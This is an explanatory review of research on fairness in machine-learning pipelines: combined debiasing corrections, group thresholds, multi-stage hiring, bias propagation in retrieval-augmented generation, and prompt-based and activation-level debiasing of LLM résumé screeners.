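Small samples also make exact equality unrealistic. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two positives in one group and three in the other. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates can match only if the classifier finds all the positives or none. Even when rates match in a sample, they will almost certainly differ somewhat in the population.

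### Combining corrections at several stages

If bias can enter at several stages, correcting it at more than one seems natural, and Woodworth and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do so. They propose training with an approximate fairness constraint and then adjusting the output on fresh data, and they prove that this uses limited data about as efficiently as any method can. But they prove that the first step is computationally intractable in general, so their result doesn't establish what works in practice.

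Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine single corrections and 50 combinations on four tabular datasets, using logistic regression and seven measures of the gap between groups. The share of results with a gap below one percentage point rose from 2% with no correction to 12% with three. Accuracy fell steadily as they added corrections. When they compared averages, three corrections were fairer than two only half the time, but gave worse predictions 75% of the time.

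Some of the improvement in fairness came from making more mistakes. On a dataset about income, 13 of the corrections and combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women, but 10 of those raised the rate for men, women or both. Across all four datasets, the average F1 score fell from 63% with no correction to 49% with three for the disadvantaged group, and from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group.

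Results also depended on which corrections were combined. One set of three was among the best on many measures, but replacing its last step with a different output correction put it among the worst.

The study cannot show whether a combination beats one well-chosen correction. Ghai and colleagues used every method with its default settings and did not compare methods at the same level of strictness, an error that Cruz and Hardt later identified. Cruz and Hardt also avoided two of the study's four datasets because of problems with the data.

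A more controlled test found little benefit from combining corrections. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one correction for training and another for the output. They trained with the first until the disparity fell below a chosen level, then applied the second. On two tabular datasets, the combination occasionally did slightly better than either correction alone, but its results generally fell between those of the two corrections.

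Zhang and colleagues explain that the first method reduces bias in the representation, while the second adjusts only the outputs. This difference doesn't fully explain why combining them failed to help. A simpler possibility is that both methods target the same criterion, so once one has met it, the other can add little. A combination might be more useful if the methods addressed different problems, for example by correcting the labels first and the error rates afterwards, but neither study tested that.

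### Errors that cut-offs cannot reach

Changing a group's cut-off changes how many of its members are accepted, but not their order. It can therefore cancel a penalty that applies equally to everyone in the group. In the bird example from the previous section, the skewed head adds 2.9 to the score for a water background and subtracts 2.9 for a land background. A cut-off of 2.9 for water and −2.9 for land cancels this exactly. If the engineer knows the background of each picture, this gives the same 90% accuracy on both backgrounds as retraining the last layer.

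A group-specific threshold does not change the ranking within a group, so it cannot undo a penalty that affects only some members. Suppose a hiring model deducts points from applicants who attended a women's college. Lowering the cut-off for all women can raise their true positive rate to match men's. But a woman who attended such a college still ranks below an equally qualified woman who did not, and the extra places go mainly to women whom the model penalised less. Retraining the head could remove the deduction.

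New thresholds also cannot correct labels that hide the harm, as in the health-risk score, or bring back people whom an earlier stage excluded.

Group-specific thresholds also leave the scores unchanged. A recruiter who reads candidates in order of score, or a company that feeds the scores into another system, still uses the biased ranking. Each new decision needs its own cut-offs, and the engineer has to recalculate them whenever the model or the population changes.

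### Knowing the group at the moment of decision

Unlike last-layer retraining, separate cut-offs require the decision-maker to know each person's group. Many organisations don't record race or gender, and some people prefer not to state theirs.

*CAFP* (2026) queries a model twice for each person, the second time with the protected attribute changed, and averages the two outputs. This can remove the attribute's direct influence, but probably not the influence of proxies, which stay the same in both queries.

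The output correction by Zhang and colleagues estimates the group instead. Under demographic parity, it adjusts the score for each possible outcome i as follows:

adjusted score = estimated probability of i + Σ λᵢₐ · (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ).

The sum covers all groups a. pₐ(x) is the estimated probability that a person with input x belongs to group a, and ωₐ is the group's share of the population. The method learns the values λᵢₐ, which set the size and direction of the adjustment. If x contains no information about the group, pₐ(x) equals ωₐ and the score does not change. If x identifies the group with certainty, everyone in a group gets the same adjustment, which amounts to a group-specific cut-off. The correction therefore depends on how well a second model can predict people's race or gender.

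Zhang and colleagues also tested this correction on photographs, but they compared it only with other output corrections, so they did not answer the question Cruz and Hardt left open about images.

Even when the group is known, using it may be illegal. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) forbids employers to change applicants' results on employment-related tests or "use different cutoff scores" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for adjustments meant to equalise error rates. It is less clear whether a classifier that reads online biographies counts as an employment-related test. The provision does not cover lending or medical care, where other laws apply.

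Congress introduced the ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. It followed a dispute over within-group norming, which reports an applicant's rank among people of the same race instead of the raw test score. If an employer accepts everyone above the 70th percentile of their own group, the raw cut-off differs by group but the acceptance rate is the same, which is demographic parity. A committee of the National Academies had recommended that a US job-referral system continue to use score adjustments, possibly of this kind. The ban ruled out the easiest method to apply at the end of a hiring pipeline, so an employer that wants to reduce a disparity in test results has to look to earlier stages.

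## Systems with several deciding components: two-round hiring and document retrieval

Employers rarely hire on one score. They choose whom to interview and then whom to hire from those interviewed, and different people or programs may make the two decisions. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) found that making each decision fair does not in general make the final outcome fair, even with only two rounds.

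### Two fair rounds with an unfair result

Suppose groups A and B each include 100 applicants who could do the job. Round one requires a degree, and round two requires ten years of experience. In group A, 50 people have both and the other 50 have neither. In group B, 50 people have the degree and the other 50 have the experience.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
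| Pass round one, tested alone | 50 | 50 |
| Pass round two, tested alone | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both rounds | 50 | 0 |

Each requirement on its own satisfies equal opportunity, because it passes half of the qualified people in each group. Together, the requirements pass half of the qualified people in group A and nobody in group B.

The true positive rate of the whole process is a product:

P(hired | qualified, group) = P(passes round one | qualified, group) × P(passes round two | passed round one, qualified, group).

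The share of a group that is hired equals its pass rate in round one times its pass rate in round two among the applicants who reach that round. This is 0.5 × 1 for group A and 0.5 × 0 for group B. An auditor who tests round two on all applicants therefore measures the wrong pass rate.

Less extreme differences also add up. An example in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) can be adapted to two rounds of hiring. Every qualified person in group B has a 75% chance of passing each round. In group A, half of the qualified people are certain to pass each round and the other half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If the rounds are independent, 62.5% of qualified people in group A pass both, compared with 56.25% in group B. The original example has two applications where one acceptance is enough, and there group B has the advantage, with 93.75% of its qualified people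 accepted at least once, compared with 87.5% in group A. Either group can therefore be favoured overall even when their average chances are equal at each step.

### What a later round can repair

Round two cannot bring back anyone rejected in round one. Suppose round one passes 60% of the qualified people in group A and 30% of those in group B. The final true positive rate in group B is then at most 30%, even if round two accepts everyone it interviews. To equalise the rates, round two has to reduce group A's rate to 30% or below, which means rejecting at least half of the qualified people it interviews from group A. The same limit applies if round two uses a different cut-off for each group.

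The harm done by equalising the rates late depends on the number of places. With 100 qualified people in each group, round one leaves 60 in group A and 30 in group B. An employer with 20 jobs can hire ten from each group and still fill every job with a qualified person. An employer with 90 jobs can equalise the rates only by hiring 30 qualified people from each group, which leaves 30 jobs empty or filled by unqualified people. If everyone who qualifies should get something, such as medical care, the late repair only takes it away from people in group A.

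Bower and colleagues describe a case with few jobs, where correcting at the interview stage or at the hiring stage leads to the same hires on average. Their imagined company has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, and wants to interview 20 people and hire two. With equal treatment, it interviews 18 majority and 2 minority applicants and hires 1.8 and 0.2 on average. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview, it interviews 15 and 5 and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If it instead keeps the 18 and 2 interviews and makes minority interviewees three times as likely to be hired, it again hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average.

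One round can also undo a correction made in the other. If the company triples the minority's relative chance of an interview and the hiring manager then cuts its relative chance of a job to a third, the expected hires return to 1.8 and 0.2. Bower and colleagues warn that if only one or two minority applicants reach the interviews, even hiring all of them may not make the outcome fair.

### When fair parts make a fair whole

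Bower and colleagues give conditions under which fairness carries through both rounds:

- Round one passes people who are qualified for the job at the same rate in both groups.
- Round two does the same among the qualified people who reach it.
- Nobody is hired without passing round one.

Under these conditions, the overall effect of deliberate adjustments is the product of their effects in each round. If the minority's rate is 1.2 times the majority's in round one and 0.9 times in round two, it is 1.08 times the majority's overall.

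The condition on round one is the hardest to meet, because the people who screen applications may be judging something other than ability to do the job. A person can be good at the job but have a poor résumé because nobody advised them on writing one. If this is more common in one group, a screener who treats good résumés equally will still reject a larger share of that group's good workers.

Dwork and Ilvento mostly study a different criterion, individual fairness. It requires that similar people have similar chances. For two people u and v with chances p(u) and p(v),

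|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where D(u, v) measures how different they are for the task in question. Choosing D is itself a difficult judgement, and their results take it as given.

Individual fairness can fail when two decisions compete for the same person. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally suited to a job, and a web page has room for one advert. The job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods, which has good reason to think Ann is the more likely customer, bids for Ann with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, and wins whenever both bid. Ann then sees the job advert with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, whatever rule decides who wins when both bid, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result.

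Their remedy is to choose one advertiser at random and use only that advertiser's decision. If the choice is made by coin toss, Ann and Ben each see the job advert 25% of the time. The website can do this without changing either advertiser's system, but it shows fewer adverts. Ann sees an advert of any kind 65% of the time instead of 90%.

If one acceptance is enough, as with applications to several colleges, whether individually fair colleges are fair in combination depends on how selective they are. Suppose two students' chances at each college differ by 0.1, the largest difference D allows. If their chances are 0.1 and 0.2 at each of five colleges, their chances of at least one place are about 0.41 and 0.67, a difference of 0.26, which is more than D allows. If their chances are 0.5 and 0.6 at each of two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 0.75 and 0.84, a difference of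 0.09, which is within the limit. More generally, a fair set of colleges stays fair when a fair college is added if every student has at least an even chance of a place in the existing set and at least an even chance at the new college.

Later decisions can also depend on who else is present. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company could hire equally good people with equal probability but always put minority hires on a team with someone stronger, perhaps to give them a mentor. Each promotion looks fair within the team because it goes to the best person, yet the minority hires are rarely promoted. The unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with only these two steps.

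Dwork and colleagues show how to prevent this without choosing the promotion rule in advance. The company must describe the kinds of rule it might use later and give similar people similar chances of joining each relevant kind of team. The stages still need some coordination, but a manager can change the pay or promotion rule later, as long as the new rule fits the description.

### An embedder and a language model

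Similar problems arise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way of giving a language model information that it did not learn in training. An embedder converts the question and each document in a collection, called the corpus, into embeddings and selects the document whose embedding is closest to the question's. The language model then answers with that document in its prompt. Unlike a second round of hiring, the language model can ignore the document and answer from what it learned in training.

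Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested how the biases of these parts combine. They wrote questions that either a man's name or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Their score was the share of outputs that concerned a woman minus the share that concerned a man, so −1 means all outputs concerned men, 1 means all concerned women, and 0 means balance. They made a similar test for politics, with −1 for liberal and 1 for conservative.

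They fine-tuned 120 versions of a small embedder, half for each test, to favour documents about women or with conservative views to different degrees. They then connected 20 versions per test to each of six main language models. Across these systems, the results followed a straight line:

R = s·E + L + noise.

- **R** is the bias of the whole system's answers.
- **E** is the bias of the documents the embedder selects, which also reflects what the corpus contains.
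- **s** is the sensitivity, or how much R changes when E changes by one unit. At 0 the embedder's bias has no effect on the answers, and at 1 it passes through in full.
- **L** is the bias of the language model's answers when it receives no document.
- **Noise** covers everything else, such as whether the document is relevant and well written.

The gender results for Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, show how this works. The last column converts each score into percentages, on the simplifying assumption that every document or answer is about exactly one man or one woman.

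| Quantity | Score | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (L) | −0.61 | 80.5% men |
| Original embedder (E) | −0.25 | 62.5% men |
| Whole system with the original embedder (R) | −0.56 | 78% men |
| Embedder that brings the system to zero | +0.34 | 67% women |

The system became balanced only when about two-thirds of the selected documents were about women. A straight line through the original system (E = −0.25, R = −0.56) and the balanced one (E = 0.34, R = 0) has a slope of about 0.95. On that line, a system with a neutral embedder (E = 0) would have an R of about −0.32, or 66% men. This figure is interpolated from two points rather than measured, but it shows why a fair component need not make a fair system. Even if the embedder added no bias, the answers would still favour men because the language model does.

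The interpolation also shows that the separate measurements predict the whole system's bias poorly. With s = 0.95, adding the two components' biases gives 0.95 × (−0.25) − 0.61 = −0.85, while the actual value is −0.56, so the noise term has to make up the difference of 0.29. Putting a document in the prompt probably weakens the language model's own tendency, so L measured without a document overstates its effect. To use the equation, an engineer therefore has to fit it to the assembled system.

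### Why the balancing embedder depends on the language model

Setting R to zero gives the embedder bias that balances the system:

E* = −(L + noise) / s.

This value depends on the language model's own bias and its sensitivity. For gender, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.38 across the three Llama models and Gemma 27B. For politics, where the original embedder scored −0.43, it varied much more.

| Language model | Alone | System with the original embedder | Embedder bias that balances the system |
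|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

Llama 405B and Mistral had the same bias on their own and nearly the same bias with the original embedder, but they needed very different embedders to remove the bias. A nearly neutral embedder was enough for Llama 405B because it followed the documents more closely than Mistral did. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions, which here included basing the answer on the document.

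When sensitivity is low and the language model's own bias is strong, E* can lie outside the possible range of −1 to 1. This happened with Qwen 2 7B on politics, so no embedder could have balanced that system.

For most of the models, the balancing embedders were about as good as the original at putting a relevant document first, with average scores of 0.519 to 0.528 on the gender test compared with the original's 0.526. Stretching each question's embedding along a "female" direction also balanced the answers, but lowered this score to between 0.38 and 0.42.

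Choosing at random among the top three or top eight documents did not help, because most of them were about men or contained liberal views. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs*, had more success with varied retrieval in a medical system, where it reduced demographic bias but also lowered accuracy. This may be because their candidate documents were more varied to begin with.

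### When the model reads several documents

Most practical systems give the language model more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to lists of two, three and five:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + noise.

Here Eₚ is the average bias of the documents in position p, and the weight wₚ is the language model's sensitivity to that position. The researchers split the corpus into two groups, such as biographies of men and of women, and set the probability of drawing from each group at every position, rather than retraining an embedder. They then asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose between a man and a woman, or between a liberal and a conservative view, and measured their answers.

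The weights differed between models and between topics. On politics, Llama and Gemma relied most on the documents at the top of the list, while Qwen used all positions about equally. On gender, Qwen relied more on later documents. Longer lists reduced the influence of any one position. With five documents, some of the weights for gender were negative, meaning that a biography of a woman in one of those positions made the answers slightly more male on average.

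The equation predicted bias well for most combinations of documents that the researchers had not used to fit it. For politics, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation. For gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. Gemma refused to answer about half of the gender questions with five documents, which may be why the equation fitted poorly.

Zhao and colleagues then used the equation to choose the most relevant documents that would keep the predicted bias within 0.1 of zero. The actual bias was within this limit in 17 of 24 settings. With two documents, for example, Llama's gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, while Qwen's political bias overshot, going from −0.38 to 0.14. Correcting gender bias reduced relevance more than correcting political bias did, because the corpus contained fewer relevant documents about women.

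### Which component contributes most

The same experiments show that the main source of bias can change with the topic.

| | Gender | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | −0.49 | 0 |
| Retriever | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama alone | −0.07 | −0.72 |
| Llama with one document | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Llama with five documents | −0.66 | −0.25 |

The language model was close to neutral on gender, but biased retrieval made its answers strongly male. It had a strong political bias, which fairly balanced retrieval reduced by more than half.

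The bias of a language model alone also depends on the form of the question. Llama 8B had a gender score of −0.52 when Kim and colleagues asked it to name someone, but −0.07 when Zhao and colleagues asked the same version to choose between two names. L therefore describes a model on a particular test, so an engineer can't copy it from a published audit.

A score of zero can also mean that the model gave no answers. Mistral scored 0 on gender without documents because it refused every question. With one document, it refused 0.9% of the questions and scored −0.78, a strong preference. An audit of the language model alone would have found no gender preference.

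*Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024) varied the components, including optional ones that condense the documents or decide whether to retrieve at all. According to Zhao and colleagues, the retriever and the language model were both main contributors to unfairness.

Results from other studies conflict on whether retrieval increases or reduces bias overall. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, tested several language models and corpora on more than 13 types of social bias and found that retrieval reduced it. Asking the models to reason step by step improved accuracy but increased bias. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, found that retrieval widened accuracy gaps between groups of questions, such as those about popular and obscure subjects.

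These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Parihar and Cheng looked for stereotyped answers, while Dehghan and McDonald compared the quality of the Wikipedia articles and titles that the systems wrote. Retrieval can make a system's answers less stereotyped and still help more with some subjects than others.

Dehghan and McDonald also separated three possible influences on accuracy: how many of a group's documents the retriever supplied, how much those documents improved the answers, and how much the language model relied on them. Each could be strongly associated with accuracy for that group, either positively or negatively. Supplying more documents about a neglected group may therefore not improve the answers about it.

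A more recent experiment shows that the bias of retrieval can differ from the bias of the answers. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked questions with two correct answers, one a man and one a woman, and counted how often the system named only one of them. On one dataset, the woman's Wikipedia article was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents given to the language model in eight of nine topics, but the system's answers favoured the man in four of the nine.

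### When one part is replaced

Kim and colleagues' correction deliberately offsets one bias with another, so it can fail when either changes. The same risk exists in the German Credit pipeline described earlier, where two data-preparation steps offset each other by accident.

Suppose that an engineer balances a system and then replaces the language model. If the new model has sensitivity s′ and its own balancing point E*′, the straight-line relation gives

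new system bias = s′ · (E* − E*′).

Lines fitted to the points in the political table give rough estimates of the bias that results when a model is paired with an embedder that balances a different model. The embedder that balances Mistral would give Llama 405B a conservative bias of about +0.49, roughly as large as its original liberal bias of −0.47. The embedder that balances Llama 405B would leave Mistral with a liberal bias of about −0.27. Gemma 27B's bias would barely change with either embedder, so an embedder could also do little to correct a serious bias in it.

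Replacing the language model with a less biased one could unbalance the system. If Llama 70B's successor were equally sensitive to documents but had no gender bias, the embedder with a bias of +0.34 would push the answers to about +0.32 in favour of women. With a neutral embedder, the new system would be balanced. Neutral parts are therefore easier to replace, but they don't balance a system while another part is biased.

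Small changes to the corpus seem less dangerous than large ones. Kim and colleagues varied the share of documents about men and women in a small test corpus, and also the mix of political views. An embedder that balanced the system on an evenly split corpus still worked after slight changes to the mix. Larger changes shifted the answers roughly in proportion. For an embedder with a very strong reverse bias, the relation was no longer linear, so its effect would be harder to predict.

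The embedder may need replacing too. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared embedders that match job-related texts and found that the effect of text length on gender bias varied unpredictably between them. Some were similarly biased on short and long texts, while one favoured masculine wording more on long ones. An offset calculated for short queries might therefore fail on long ones, even with the same embedder.

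An average can also hide biases that offset each other. In Park and colleagues' original system, the gender gap averaged over nine topics was only −0.04 percentage points. The average size of the gap within a topic, ignoring direction, was 1.75 points, because the system favoured men on some topics and women on others. These gaps are small, but larger ones could cancel in the same way.

Park and colleagues tried Kim and colleagues' approach of tuning the retriever in one direction. This reduced the average size of the gap on the test questions only from 1.69 to 1.62 points. Most topics that had favoured women moved towards balance, but most that had favoured men moved further from it. The gap for actors and filmmakers, for example, grew from 2.1 to 3.2 points. Tuning a separate retriever for each topic reduced the average to 1.18.

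The most effective correction changed the reranker, which chooses the best few of the 30 documents the retriever supplies. For each document, the researchers checked which person the language model named after reading it. They trained a separate version of the reranker for each topic to prefer documents that led to the neglected answer. This halved the average gap, to 0.83 points, without reducing accuracy. A reranker can't bring back a document that the retriever left out, just as round two of hiring can't bring back a candidate rejected in round one.

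The method also worked with other components, though less well, reducing the average gap by 33% with a different reranker and by 31% and 33% with two different language models. The researchers appear to have trained the rerankers afresh for each combination, so the results support reusing the method but don't show that a finished correction can be moved from one system to another. Before any correction, the direction of the bias could also depend on the reranker. On questions about former countries, the system favoured women by 1.2 points with one reranker and men by 0.3 points with the other.

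Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the balancing embedder before testing it. They recommend choosing one for each system, using a language model of similar sensitivity and questions like those real users will ask. They also note that a new prompt could change the sensitivity. An engineer who relies on an offset should therefore measure the whole system again after changing the language model, the embedder or the prompt, and check individual topics as well as the average.

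Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair RAG*, automate part of this adjustment. Their system first reorders the retrieved documents to bring them closer to a target mix of groups, then measures any remaining imbalance and makes small changes to the language model's output scores to compensate. On an occupation classification task, this gave the smallest gap between groups of the methods they compared and largely preserved performance. If a new embedder retrieves a more skewed set of documents, the correction can adjust without retraining. A new language model would probably still need to be tested, because the same documents can affect its answers by a different amount.

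## Language models steered by prompts

A language model can also do a whole task by itself. For example, an employer might paste a job description and a résumé into a prompt, ask for a yes or no, and treat the reply as the decision. Nobody trains a head or changes any weights, so there is no task training that could overwrite a bias the model already has. The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to be fair.

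### One measure before and after prompting

Studies of the bias transfer hypothesis in fine-tuned models often used one measure for the pretrained model and another for the finished system. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues used the same measure for both. They tested two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains a pronoun and two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The pronoun can refer to only one occupation in half of the sentences and to either in the rest.

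The researchers first had each model continue a text and compared the probabilities it gave to the two occupations. They then put the same problem to it as a multiple-choice question, either alone or after a few worked examples. Their measure, selection bias, is calculated for each occupation as

share of "he" sentences in which the model picks it − share of "she" sentences in which the model picks it.

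Suppose a model picks "mechanic" in 70% of the sentences with "he" and 40% of those with "she". Its selection bias for mechanics is +30 points. If it picks "nurse" in 35% of the "he" sentences and 75% of the "she" sentences, its selection bias for nurses is −40 points. Ignoring the signs, the average bias is 35 points, and the ideal is 0.

Across 40 occupations, gender selection bias before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For other characteristics, the researchers used questions about people from different groups and a different bias score. The correlation was at least 0.98 for age but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. These figures are less informative than the one for gender. The age calculation compares only two groups, old and not old, over five runs, so a high correlation mostly means that the same group had the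 higher score before and after prompting.

As with RoBERTa, these correlations describe the pattern of bias across occupations and not its size. The results for Llama 3 70B show how far the two can diverge:

| Prompt | Average selection bias | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model continues a text) | 21.96% | – |
| Plain question | 9.88% | 0.94 |
| Question with an anti-bias instruction | 11.81% | 0.94 |
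| Question asked first with neutral placeholders | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| Question after reversed stereotypes | 28.96% | −0.80 |

The plain question more than halved the bias, although the ranking of occupations hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from the multiple-choice format, which allows the answer "Unknown". If a model gives that answer more often, it picks each occupation less often, which lowers selection bias even if the model's associations have not changed.

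In the last row, the prompt began by stating, for example, that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This reversed the pattern, and the average bias nearly tripled compared with the plain question because the model now made large errors in the other direction. By correlation alone, this prompt looks like the most effective correction.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt-based correction worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. That seems right for ordinary instructions. The anti-bias instruction slightly increased the bias of both Llama 3 70B and Falcon when it came with a plain question, but reduced Llama's from 11.18% to 9.71% when the prompt also included three examples. The placeholder method did better than their summary suggests, since it lowered the average gender bias in all four models. However, it also lowered Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous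 sentences from 92.8% to 77.1%.

Worked examples also affected the size of the bias more than its pattern. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 30.64% when given 100 examples that agreed with stereotypes, and 15.13% when given 100 that contradicted them. The contradicting examples were chosen to concentrate on the occupations where the model was most biased. The correlation stayed above 0.9 in both cases.

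The researchers claim only a correlation. A causal test would change the model's associations and check whether its prompted answers changed too. They came closest with Mistral, where they replaced the outputs of the ten attention heads that responded most differently to stereotypical and other pairings of pronoun and occupation. Average selection bias before prompting fell from 34% to 27%, but they did not report whether prompted answers changed.

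### Why an instruction is different from training

To see what a prompt can change, write a model's score for a job applicant in a simplified form:

score = qualifications + b(prompt) × group.

Here group membership is coded as 1 or 0, and b is the weight the model gives it under a particular prompt. Earlier training fixed how b depends on the prompt. Adding an instruction to the prompt changes b, possibly to zero, but an engineer can find the new value only by testing. If someone later adds a paragraph about the company, b may change again.

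Training on task data changes the model's dependence on a shortcut because each error adjusts the weights, as in the yellow-square example. Prompting does not adjust the weights, so a biased decision made under an instruction to be fair does not change how the model treats the next applicant. Training corrects only the shortcuts that the task data contradict, but its effect does not depend on how an instruction is worded.

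### Anti-bias instructions in simple and realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much the effect of an anti-bias instruction depends on the rest of the prompt. In hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés for information-technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on equal opportunity.

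The instructions appeared to work in a simple prompt. The average gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was 2 percentage points or less in all four open models tested. The researchers then added a real company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the average gap grew to about 10 points in Gemma-3 12B and 12 in Mistral Small 24B. Mistral's gap was 15 points under one instruction. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

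Commercial models behaved similarly. The table gives the gap in favour of Black candidates, averaged over the four instructions and rounded to whole points.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, reasoning first | Meta's details, reasoning first, very selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Asking Gemini for a short explanation before its answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

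Part of the explanation may be simpler. The models accepted most candidates in the simple test, often more than 80%, and a preference changes few decisions when nearly everyone passes. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve, and one group's scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation. A cut-off that accepts 95% of the lower-scoring group accepts 97% of the other, while one that accepts 50% of the lower-scoring group accepts 60% of the other, so the same preference produces a gap five times as large. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% when the prompt became realistic.

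This cannot be the full explanation, because Gemma-3 12B very slightly favoured white candidates in the simple test. But it does mean a screening test in which almost everyone passes is a poor test.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction inside the model, related to the erasure methods for embeddings. It leaves the weights alone and edits the activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers as the model reads a prompt:

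1. Run the model on short invented texts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Take the difference between the averages, rescaled and set to length 1, as the direction u for race. Do the same for gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (v · u − b)u.

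If white candidates average 3 along this direction and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2. Setting the value to 0, as ordinary projection does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, probably because 0 was too far from the values they normally produce.

With Meta's details in the prompt, the edit reduced the average racial gap to less than 1 point in each of the four open models. It also worked when the résumés had no names and instead signaled race through an alumni group, either at historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College or at Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from texts with no connection to those colleges, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

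The averages somewhat understate the remaining bias. Mistral's remaining gaps under the four instructions were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of white candidates and 0.9 and 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates, which largely cancel when averaged. A company would use only one prompt, so its gap could be larger than the average. The largest gap left under any single instruction was 5.4 points, between women and men in Gemma-3 12B.

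The edit also changed some models' overall acceptance rates. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. In Mistral, the rate for white candidates stayed at about a third, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%. Equal rates can therefore come from accepting more people or fewer, so an employer would need to adjust the overall rate separately. Scores on a standard exam of general knowledge fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. The main practical obstacle is that the method requires changing a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models cannot do.

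### Résumé-screening tests from 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest recent audit. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, using a bare prompt with no anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

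The absence of a gap is encouraging but doesn't mean that names had no effect. If b pairs favour the white-sounding name, c favour the Black-sounding one, and there are n pairs in all, then

gap = (b − c) / n.

For GPT-3.5, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. The gap is zero whenever b equals c, even if both are large. Each of the later models, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers to the two names in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Some of these differences could be random variation in the models' output. The prompts contained little beyond the job title, company, location and profile, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would respond to the realistic prompts with which Karvonen and Marks found bias.

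Other tests found effects of different sizes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each candidate's characteristics explicitly and tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Later training stages account for most of these effects. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which used profiles from a European freelance marketplace, found little discrimination on average, but the model weighted skills and experience differently across groups.

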